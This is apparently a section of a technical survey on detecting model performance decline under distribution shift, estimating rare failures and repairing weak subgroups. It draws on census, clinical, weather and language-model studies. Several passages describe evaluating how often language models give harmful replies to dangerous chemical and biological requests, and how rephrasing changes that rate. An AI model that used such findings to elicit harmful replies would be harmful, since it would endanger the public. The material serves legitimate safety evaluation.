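Singh and colleagues first tested SHIFT on artificial data in which they had changed either the outcomes or the inputs. They compared it with KCI and MMD, two general tests for differences between data sets. The table gives each test's power over repeated simulations.

| Simulated change | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift in one group | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.70) | 0.26 | 0.06 |
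| Covariate shift | 0.94 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.00 | 0.46 |

In the outcome simulation, the affected group made up 7.8% of the data and overall accuracy fell by only half a point. SHIFT missed the change in almost half of the data sets. It was better at detecting a decline than at identifying which group was affected. The accuracy of its candidate groups in matching the true group was 73.7% for outcome shift and only 41.9% for covariate shift. A significant result is therefore good evidence that some group has got worse, but the description of the group may be wrong.

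The first case study used US census data. A neural network trained to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana, where public insurance was twice as common. SHIFT found both kinds of shift. The group it found for outcome shift made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and accuracy in that group fell 19.4 points. Singh and colleagues sorted the 34 variables into five categories, and SHIFT's second stage flagged demographic variables as an explanation for both shifts.

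In the second study, a model that predicted whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days lost 6.1 points when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The group that SHIFT found for covariate shift made up 41.8% of patients at the second hospital, and its accuracy was 15.4 points lower. For both shifts, the leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits, which was also by far the most important variable in the model.

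When the same variable explains both shifts, its definition may have changed. Singh and colleagues checked how each hospital's data had been prepared and found that the visits had been extracted differently. After they corrected the count, covariate shift no longer caused a significant decline in any group. They don't report whether the outcome shift disappeared too. There was also a possible clinical explanation, since patients at safety-net hospitals go to emergency departments for different reasons. An evaluator who accepted that explanation without checking the data might have retrained the model on a faulty variable.

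Singh and colleagues also applied the first stage to the toxic comments in WILDS, comparing comments that mention women with the rest. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the comments that mention women, but SHIFT detected a group in which covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. The second stage needs variables that people can interpret, which text doesn't provide, so the researchers used a language model to help examine the comments. Comments in the affected group tended to be about politics, race and identity.

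### When the group is rare

The two groups with reported sizes make up about 42% and 51% of the target data, so they are far larger than the rare groups in this report. The simulations and case studies all used a minimum group size of 5%. If a model's performance collapses on a group that makes up 0.5% of cases, both null hypotheses can still be true, because they don't cover groups that small. A negative result is therefore no evidence that the model still performs well on that group.

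The evaluator can lower the minimum, but the test then needs more data. Singh and colleagues detected some changes in data sets of 500 cases, where a 5% group has only 25, but they recommend groups of at least 100 cases. For a 0.5% group, that means 20,000 cases in each period. Even 100 cases may not be enough. The group in the outcome simulation had about 156, and SHIFT detected its decline only 56% of the time.

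Both case studies also compare places rather than time periods. The same mathematics applies to two periods, and a hospital could easily change how it counts emergency visits when it replaces its records system. But these studies don't show how well SHIFT detects changes that build up over several years.

If the rare group already has a name, the evaluator can skip the search and calculate the two parts directly, but the result will be imprecise. Fifty cases may be enough to detect a large decline but too few to explain it. Suppose the group in the first example had 50 cases in the old period, ten of them high-risk, and the model got three of those ten wrong. The Wilson interval for that 30% error rate runs from 11% to 60%. Even if we treat the later error rate of 40% as exact, the part due to outcome shift could be anywhere from −10 to +15 points.

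Because the group is so small, a specialist can read every case. The evaluator can also look for changed variables in the whole data set. This doesn't require a large sample from the group, because a new way of counting emergency visits, for example, would probably affect many patients outside it.

### How often outcome shift is the cause

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used Cai and colleagues' method to measure the causes of decline in five collections of census and traffic data. They call their benchmark WhyShift. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 comparisons, and outcome shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these (80% according to the paper's introduction). They suggest this is because tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what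 a model needs to label it.

They examined seven comparisons in more detail:

| Task | Change | Accuracy lost | Share due to outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
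| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 points | 0% |

Among the natural shifts that Liu and colleagues studied, covariate shift dominated only in the one comparison over time. An evaluator therefore can't use the 87.2% figure to predict how a model will do when it is used in the same place as time passes. The New York result isn't enough either, since it covers one task in one state. None of these figures describe rare groups, because Liu and colleagues decomposed the decline for each population as a whole.

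In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) studied 242 medical outcomes between 2015 and 2020, using claims from over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. They counted a temporal shift only if the newer model did significantly better. Like the reference models of Iovine and colleagues, the newer model helps to separate the effect of the older model's age from the difficulty of the cases, which the two-part decomposition can't do.

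Ji and colleagues found a shift in the population as a whole in 9.7% of their 1,010 tasks, and a shift in at least one subpopulation in 93.0%. They searched for each subpopulation on one part of the data, tested it on another, and corrected for the number of tests, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the second figure. But they allowed the outcome to help define a subpopulation. For example, if screening for a cancer starts at 45 instead of 50, the affected group could be people aged 45 to 50 who received a diagnosis, and nobody can identify that group at the time of prediction.

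Selecting cases by outcome also creates the problem seen with record temperatures. If a disease becomes more common, the newer model will predict it more often and will look better on the people who got it, even if it raises more false alarms among everyone else. Some of the 93% may come from this effect. The search also tries to include every case on which the older model does worse, so it isn't designed to isolate rare groups. The study supports checking more than the population average after only a year, but it doesn't show that 93% of models are failing a group that a hospital could recognise in advance.

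### Matching the fix to the cause

Different causes call for different fixes, and the experiments by Cai, Liu, Singh and their colleagues include an example of most of them.

| Likely cause | Fix to try first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases that the training data already contain | Give those cases more weight in training | Employment model trained on too many people aged 25 or under: accuracy rose from 69% to 80% |
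| Kinds of case missing from the training data | Collect and label new cases of those kinds | Employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under: accuracy rose from 66% to 73% |
| An unrecorded variable that affects the outcome | Add the variable | Employment model moved from West Virginia to Maryland: adding education raised accuracy from 61% to 70% |
| A different outcome for the same old predicted risk | Recalibrate the probabilities | Everyone with a predicted risk of 10% now has a true risk of 15% (invented) |
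| A variable recorded or extracted differently | Correct the data pipeline | Emergency visits in the readmission study |

The three employment examples come from Cai and colleagues, who created each problem deliberately and so knew the right fix. In practice the cause is less obvious. Liu and colleagues looked for the people most affected by outcome shift when an income model from California was applied to Puerto Rico. These were college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education, and the researchers guessed that language might matter in those jobs. Adding each person's English proficiency reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. It gave no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a variable that helps with one shift may not help with another.

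Liu and colleagues also found that adding 250 people from the affected group in Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy there more than adding 250 people chosen at random. They call this result preliminary. If it holds more widely, diagnosing why a group got worse could let developers label much less data.

Recalibration needs the least new data because it keeps the model's ranking of patients and only adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes. It works if patients with the same old predicted risk now have the same actual risk. If they don't, the developer needs another variable or a new model.

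Another choice is whether to change the model for everyone or only for the affected group. Singh and colleagues compared these options in the insurance study, using data from 2,000 people in Louisiana for the updates. The general update retrained the model on all variables. The targeted update used demographic variables to adjust the original predictions, but only for the group that SHIFT had found. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals.

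| Model | Everyone | Group found by SHIFT | Group harmed by the general update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 (0.670 to 0.714) | 0.590 (0.553 to 0.623) | not given |
| General update | 0.730 (0.710 to 0.750) | 0.673 (0.640 to 0.704) | 0.418 (0.246 to 0.592) |
| Targeted update | 0.748 (0.728 to 0.768) | 0.677 (0.644 to 0.704) | 0.664 (0.468 to 0.836) |

Both updates clearly helped the group that SHIFT had found. Singh and colleagues conclude that the targeted update is better in every respect, but this is less certain because the two updates' intervals overlap in all three columns. The overlap doesn't prove that the updates are equally good. Both were tested on the same people, so comparing the results person by person would be more sensitive. The large gap in the last column should also be treated with caution, because the researchers found that group by searching for people on whom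 the general update did badly, which likely favoured the targeted update.

The result shows why developers should check other groups after any general update. It is weaker evidence about updates targeted at rare groups, because the group in this study made up about half the population and could supply roughly 1,000 of the 2,000 cases. A group making up 0.5% of the population would supply about ten.

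## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test set

Suppose a model fails once in every 100,000 uses. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for 10,000 tests. We should expect ten failures in a million uses after launch. By the rule of three, we would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000.

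The gap between the number of cases tested and the number met in use is especially wide for language models, which answer billions of queries a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent at that scale.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in different ways. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so every query might produce a bad reply once in 100,000 attempts. Or one query in 100,000 might produce a bad reply every time. Repeating the same test queries would eventually reveal the random failures, but it can't reveal failures on a kind of query that the test set lacks.

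Researchers estimate failures too rare to appear in the test set by extrapolating from near-failures, or by sampling failures more often and then correcting for the higher rate. They also construct cases missing from the historical data, though these often show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a query produces an unwanted output. An evaluator can measure this probability even if the model never produces the output during testing. The method then has five steps:

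1. Measure the probability p for each evaluation query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert that score back to a probability.

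The result is a forecast for the worst query in deployment. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The maximums of many kinds of data approach one of three distributions as the sample grows. If the scores approach the one called Gumbel, log S falls in a nearly straight line at the top. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is a half in this invented example:

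| One query in | Probability of the unwanted output | Score ψ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

An evaluator who sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the line predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in ten attempts.

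Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all since superseded. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

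| Forecast of the worst query | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 and 72% figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. The forecasts are often useful but occasionally very wrong. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

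In most of these tests, the unwanted output was one fixed sentence, because a program can compute its probability without sampling. Real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled hundreds of replies per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. They included only substances for which each of 100 queries produced the keyword in fewer than half of its replies. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten.

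Even when the worst query carries little risk, the combined risk across many queries can be high. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 evaluation queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### When the line points too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same method on real users' prompts marked as toxic. The unwanted output was a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated less than tenfold and both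 sets came from a random split of the same prompts.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the measured scores. For some distributions it bends, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The method also assumes that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Suppose a dangerous kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. A million deployment queries will contain about 100 of them, but an evaluation set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast may be far too low.

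A smaller bias works in the opposite direction. The usual fitting procedure assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the chance of exceeding it, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is lower than that. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low.

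A better forecasting formula may not solve the problem of kinds of input that are missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3. The forecast then describes the fine-tuned model, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

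### Sampling failures more often and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws from a process in which failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain query once in 10,000 attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is about 95%. Suppose an altered version of the model produces each of the same harmful replies 1,000 times as often, so that one reply in ten is harmful. We should then expect 50 harmful replies in 500 attempts. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 13% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 560,000 attempts for the same precision.

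In general, an evaluator draws k replies x₁ to xₖ from the altered model and calculates:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

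An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in most runs. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the original and altered models both produce 5 times in 100,000. A run of 500 samples has about a 2.5% chance of including one. Most runs will therefore give an estimate of about 5 in 100,000, half the true value, and a few will give an estimate about 20 times too high. The evaluator could not tell from a typical run that a whole kind of failure is missing.

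In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open language models and 313 harmful requests. They built altered versions of each model that gave harmful replies more often, then chose the version whose harmful replies best matched the original's. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model available only through a company's service.

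The estimates were checked against 10,000 replies per request drawn directly from the original models. Importance sampling generally agreed with these results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This reduction is far smaller than in the invented example, probably because the weights of real replies vary widely. It was largest where failures were rarest, including in separate tests on invented facts and excessive agreement with the user.

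Direct sampling can't reliably check estimates of very low failure rates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will contain no failures. Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so their lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, were not checked directly.

The direct samples also show that testing one reply per request can be misleading. When the researchers took only each model's most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the program that judged the replies. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies about 63% of the time.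 Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. The rarer the failure, the lower the judge's false-alarm rate must be, so people should read at least a sample of the flagged replies.

Estimating how often rare *inputs* cause a failure is harder, because someone has to find those inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs lead to a particular output in small models with one to four layers that always give their most likely output. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that search for suitable inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero.

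Their alternative, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each. At each step, the program keeps the cases closest to the target, makes varied copies of them, and measures what share of the copies gets closer. The method works on the network's internal activity instead of text, which avoids the search for inputs but requires an assumption about how that activity is distributed.

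Whether this method was better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. An underestimate can hide a danger, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted checks. Parulekar and Liu developed a proper score that lets the evaluator set these penalties and stays finite when the estimate is zero. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could win because its estimates tended to be too high. An evaluator should therefore set the penalties before choosing a method.

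### Constructing cases that history lacks

Dorman and colleagues distinguish estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. Constructing a case is a form of exploration. Developers can study the case and use it to prove that a failure is possible, but they can't tell from it how often the failure occurs unless the method that produced it also tracked probabilities.

Some programs search for inputs on which a language model fails. Jones and colleagues describe two ways such a search can mislead. It can find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, and it can miss common ones by searching the wrong kinds of input or stopping too early. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Even when a search does find a failure, ordinary users may never encounter it, although someone looking for it deliberately might.

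*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) applies a similar search to weather. A gray swan is a plausible extreme event that has not happened yet. Hakim and Agrawal took five real hurricanes and looked for small changes to the earlier weather that would have sent the storms into the US East Coast, as an unusual westward turn sent Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

The program runs a forecast from the weather recorded two to four days before the target time. It then calculates a loss that grows the further the forecast is from very low pressure where Sandy came ashore. Large changes to the starting weather also add to the loss. Because the forecasting model is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the loss. It adjusts all the values to reduce the loss and repeats this 1,000 times.

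For Hurricane Fiona (2022), the unaltered forecast put the storm near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa). The altered forecast put it off the mid-Atlantic coast at 919 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. The altered forecasts for the other four hurricanes also showed storms stronger than Sandy, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

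Hakim and Agrawal state that these results don't show how likely such a storm is. They also changed Fiona's starting weather at random 1,000 times, with changes of about the same average size, and none of the resulting forecasts came close to the constructed storm. This shows that the storm is hard to reach by chance, but the random changes don't represent how often such conditions occur in nature. The constructed storm depends on a mass of cold air about as cold as any that two nearby weather stations had recorded at that time of year, which is one clue to how rare those conditions are.

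The model's grid is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. It gave the ordinary Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa, while the real storm's was 930 to 935, so its figures for the constructed storms should be treated with caution. Finer versions of the model, started from the same altered weather, gave 927 and 929 hPa in nearly the same place, but they don't resolve the core either.

### Testing a storm generator on withheld extremes

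A generative model can produce many new extremes, and an evaluator can test it by withholding real extremes from its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built StormGen, which generates the rest of a storm from its first hours of rain. They trained it on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. For one experiment, they removed from the training data all 96 storm sequences beyond a set boundary in duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. This resembles the earlier experiment in which a weather model trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms.

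StormGen generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. It received the storm's initial rainfall and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm, but not the storm's duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's duration and its peak. StormGen can therefore produce storms beyond its training range. The 34.4% is not the probability of such a storm, because the researchers had asked for an extreme one.

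In a separate test, they took the most severe 2% of a reference set of storms and counted how many had a close match in each of three catalogues:

| Catalogue | Severe storms with a close match |
|---|---|
| StormGen | 45% |
| Observed storms, same number | 33% |
| Observed storms moved to new locations | 3% |

The intervals for the first two rows overlap, so Tsao and colleagues conclude only that StormGen matches a real catalogue of the same size. For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall over one group of watersheds was 268 mm in the following 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and its creators say its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate frequencies.

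The StormGen paper also reports that adding scenarios to a short record fills gaps in the flood responses it covers. But the test used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output, so it can't show how much StormGen itself would help flood planners. The figures in the introduction also differ from those in the results.

### Constructed cases with a known probability

Some methods can both construct a rare event and estimate its frequency. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) starts with 400 simulations of a summer in a physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecasts which simulations are heading towards a heat wave. The program copies those simulations, ends some of the others, and adjusts how much weight each remaining simulation carries in the final estimate. If it replaces one simulation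 with two copies, each copy gets half the original weight. The copies then diverge, producing many different heat waves, and the program adds up the weights of the simulations with heat waves to estimate the probability of one.

The climate model is simple enough that the researchers could also run 50,000 ordinary simulations as a reference. The 400 guided simulations gave accurate frequencies even for heat waves expected once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For heat waves expected once in 10,000 years, the method generally needed about 100 times less computation than direct simulation, though in France the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and then fell to 10.

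They also fitted an extreme-value curve to ordinary sets of 400 simulations, much as Jones and colleagues do with queries. The curve's uncertainty range included the correct frequencies, but for the rarest events that range was up to four times wider than with guided sampling. The curve also depended heavily on which simulated years were used to fit it.

The AI model could guide the simulations even though it was a poor substitute for them. When the researchers used it alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur every few decades. In the combined method, its forecasts affect only which simulations the program copies, and the weights correct for that choice. The method still estimates frequencies in the climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely these match the real world.

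### When deployment stops resembling evaluation

All these estimates depend on the mix of queries they are based on. Suppose a certain kind of query makes up one in a million queries during evaluation, and the model fails on 10% of that kind. It then causes one failure per 10 million queries overall. If that kind grows to one query in a thousand, it causes one failure per 10,000, a thousandfold increase, even though the model hasn't changed. An estimate that was correct before the growth may therefore be useless afterwards.

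Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study shifts between the two. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but warn that people with bad intentions adapt to the model and that users find new purposes for it. A trial with early users can make the evaluation set more realistic, but they note that it doesn't handle changes over time.

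Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of their requests in 25 ways, without trying to get round the refusals. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. This suggests that an old estimate could become wrong if people change how they phrase their requests, even if they keep asking for the same things.

The same researchers used 30% of these 7,725 phrasings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the phrasings at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both parts. The result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests from the same period, but the experiment didn't test new kinds of request or later requests.

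Weather estimates have a similar weakness. Lancelin and colleagues validated their method in a climate that doesn't change, where "once in 10,000 years" has a fixed meaning. They suggest applying it to simulations of a warming climate, which would need a separate estimate for each stage of warming. Real weather records are also so short that one event can change an estimate. Tsao and colleagues cite the 2018 update of official rainfall estimates for Texas, which included Hurricane Harvey for the first time. Around Houston, the update raised the estimate of the 24-hour rainfall with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year by more than 3 inches.

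If only the mix of queries changes, but the model, its settings and the definition of harm stay the same, an evaluator can update the estimate without starting again. As with the aggregate error, the evaluator multiplies the failure probability for each kind of query by that kind's current share of all queries, then adds the results. This method can't account for kinds of queries that nobody has tested, and it becomes unreliable if the queries within a kind change.

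A temporal split would show how accurate a forecast remains after such changes. The evaluator could fit the line to January queries and compare its forecast with the highest scores measured in each later month. A random split of the January queries would provide a baseline. If the forecast is accurate on the random split but too low in later months, the incoming queries have probably changed. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues ran this test, so their published errors indicate how accurate forecasts are for larger numbers of similar queries, but not for next year's queries.

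## Repairing a weak group and watching it in use

Once an evaluator has confirmed that a group is weak, developers can collect more cases from it, correct the data or change how they train the model. Researchers have mostly studied changes to training, which often work with the cases developers already have. But a change that helps the group at launch may stop helping later, so someone has to keep measuring the model's performance on the group after launch.

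### What each repair optimises

A model's loss is a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, Σp_g L_g, where p_g is a group's share of the training data and L_g is the group's average loss. Reweighting multiplies each case's loss by a factor proportional to 1/p_g, so that every group counts equally. Resampling, which *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes as drawing rare cases more often or common ones less often, has a similar effect.

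Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) considers only the group with the highest loss:

minimise over models f: max over groups g of L_g(f)

These objectives can disagree. Suppose a rare group makes up 2% of the training data, and a developer considers two changes to a model.

| Model | Loss, common group | Loss, rare group | Average loss | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
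| Original | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.216 | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| Change A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.259 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Change B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.361 | 0.625 | 0.90 |

Both changes raise the average loss. If the groups are weighted equally, only A is an improvement. Both are improvements under the group DRO objective, even though B helps the rare group only a little and harms the common group by more than that.

In practice, Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it after each training step by an amount that depends on the group's loss. With a typical step size of 0.1 and the original losses above, the rare group's weight grows by about 8% per step relative to the common group's. If the losses stayed the same, the rare group would have about 11 times the common group's weight after 30 steps.

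*Change is Hard* points out that minimising the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimising the average loss under the least favourable mix of groups. Group DRO therefore prepares a model for any change in the groups' shares. It doesn't prepare the model for outcome shift within a group, because the training cases still show the old outcomes. *ProME* (2026) likewise describes a problem where group shares can change even if the cases within each group stay the same. Group DRO can also waste training on a group whose cases are hard for any model, since that group's loss stays the highest whatever the developer does.

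Large networks can fit nearly every training case, and when they do, reweighting makes little difference to the final model. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) notes that reweighting usually needs enough regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model fits the training data.

### Repairs that need fewer group labels

Unlike reweighting and Group DRO, "Just Train Twice" (JTT) doesn't need a group label for every training case. As *Corner Cases* (2025) explains, the developer trains an ordinary model, finds the training cases it gets wrong, repeats those cases several times in the data and trains again. If the model makes many of its errors on a rare group, the second round of training gives that group more weight.

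Mislabelled cases also look like errors, though. Suppose 10,000 training cases include 200 from a rare group, and the first model gets 80 of these wrong. Its predictions match the labels on the other 9,800 cases, except for 98 that are mislabelled. If the developer counts each error 20 times, the rare group's share of the training weight rises from 2% to about 13%, but the mislabelled cases' share rises from 1% to about 15%.

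Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that an ordinary network has already learned useful features for the rare group but combines them badly. The developer retrains only the last layer, on a separate data set with equal numbers of examples from each group. A common test is Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which most waterbirds appear against water. An ordinary classifier relies on the background and misclassifies waterbirds on land. If it has also learned features of the birds themselves, retraining the last layer can make it rely more on those.

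| Repair | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | All training cases | Usually |
| Group DRO | All training cases | Usually |
| JTT | None | Usually |
| DFR | Only the balanced set for the last layer | Usually |

DFR needs the fewest labels of the methods that use groups directly, but the smallest group limits the size of its balanced set. With four groups and only ten separate cases from the rarest, that set has 40 cases unless the developer repeats some of them.

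### What SubpopBench found in 2023

*Change is Hard* introduced SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 data sets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. The researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on each data set, then trained the best one three times. In total they trained over 10,000 models. They distinguished four kinds of shift between training and test data:

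- **Spurious correlation:** a feature predicts the outcome in training but not in testing, like the background in Waterbirds.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes, such as an age band, are much rarer in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some outcomes are much rarer in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test data contain attributes that are missing from training.

For the main results, the researchers assumed that nobody had recorded the groups in either the training or the validation data, so methods such as Group DRO had to treat each class as a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the data sets.

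| Data set | Shifts present | Ordinary training | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert X-rays | Both imbalances | 41.7% | 74.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| ImageNetBG photographs | Attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
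| Living17 photographs | Attribute generalisation | 27.7% | 31.1% | 28.3% | 26.3% |
| Average of all 12 | | 59.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 66.2% |

The methods helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but helped little with attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation, apart from a few gains such as Group DRO's on Living17. In a separate experiment, balancing only the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not raise it under attribute imbalance. Balancing the data for the earlier layers gained 1.1 points under attribute imbalance, which suggests that ordinary features are sometimes inadequate for a rare group. None of the balancing schemes helped when the attribute was missing from training.

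These results are discouraging for rare groups that change over time, because a new malware family is missing from the training data and an uncommon patient group often involves attribute imbalance. Pretraining on newer or larger collections may help more than any of these repairs, since in SubpopBench, larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group performance.

### Choosing a model without group labels

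Developers also have to decide when to stop training. If they choose the version with the best average accuracy on validation data, they may discard a version that does better on the rare group. On six data sets, the SubpopBench researchers compared several ways of choosing a version with the ideal choice, which is the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Choose the version with the best | Worst-group accuracy lost, in points |
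|---|---|
| Accuracy on its worst class | 1.8 |
| Average accuracy over classes | 2.7 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Developers can calculate worst-class accuracy from the outcomes they already have, without group labels. On the CheXpert X-rays, choosing models by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points, while choosing them by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4.

This method won't protect every rare group, because a small subtype barely affects its class's accuracy. It works best when the weak group makes up much of a weak class. *Change is Hard* also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. A hospital that chooses a model by worst-group accuracy alone may get more false alarms.

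### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

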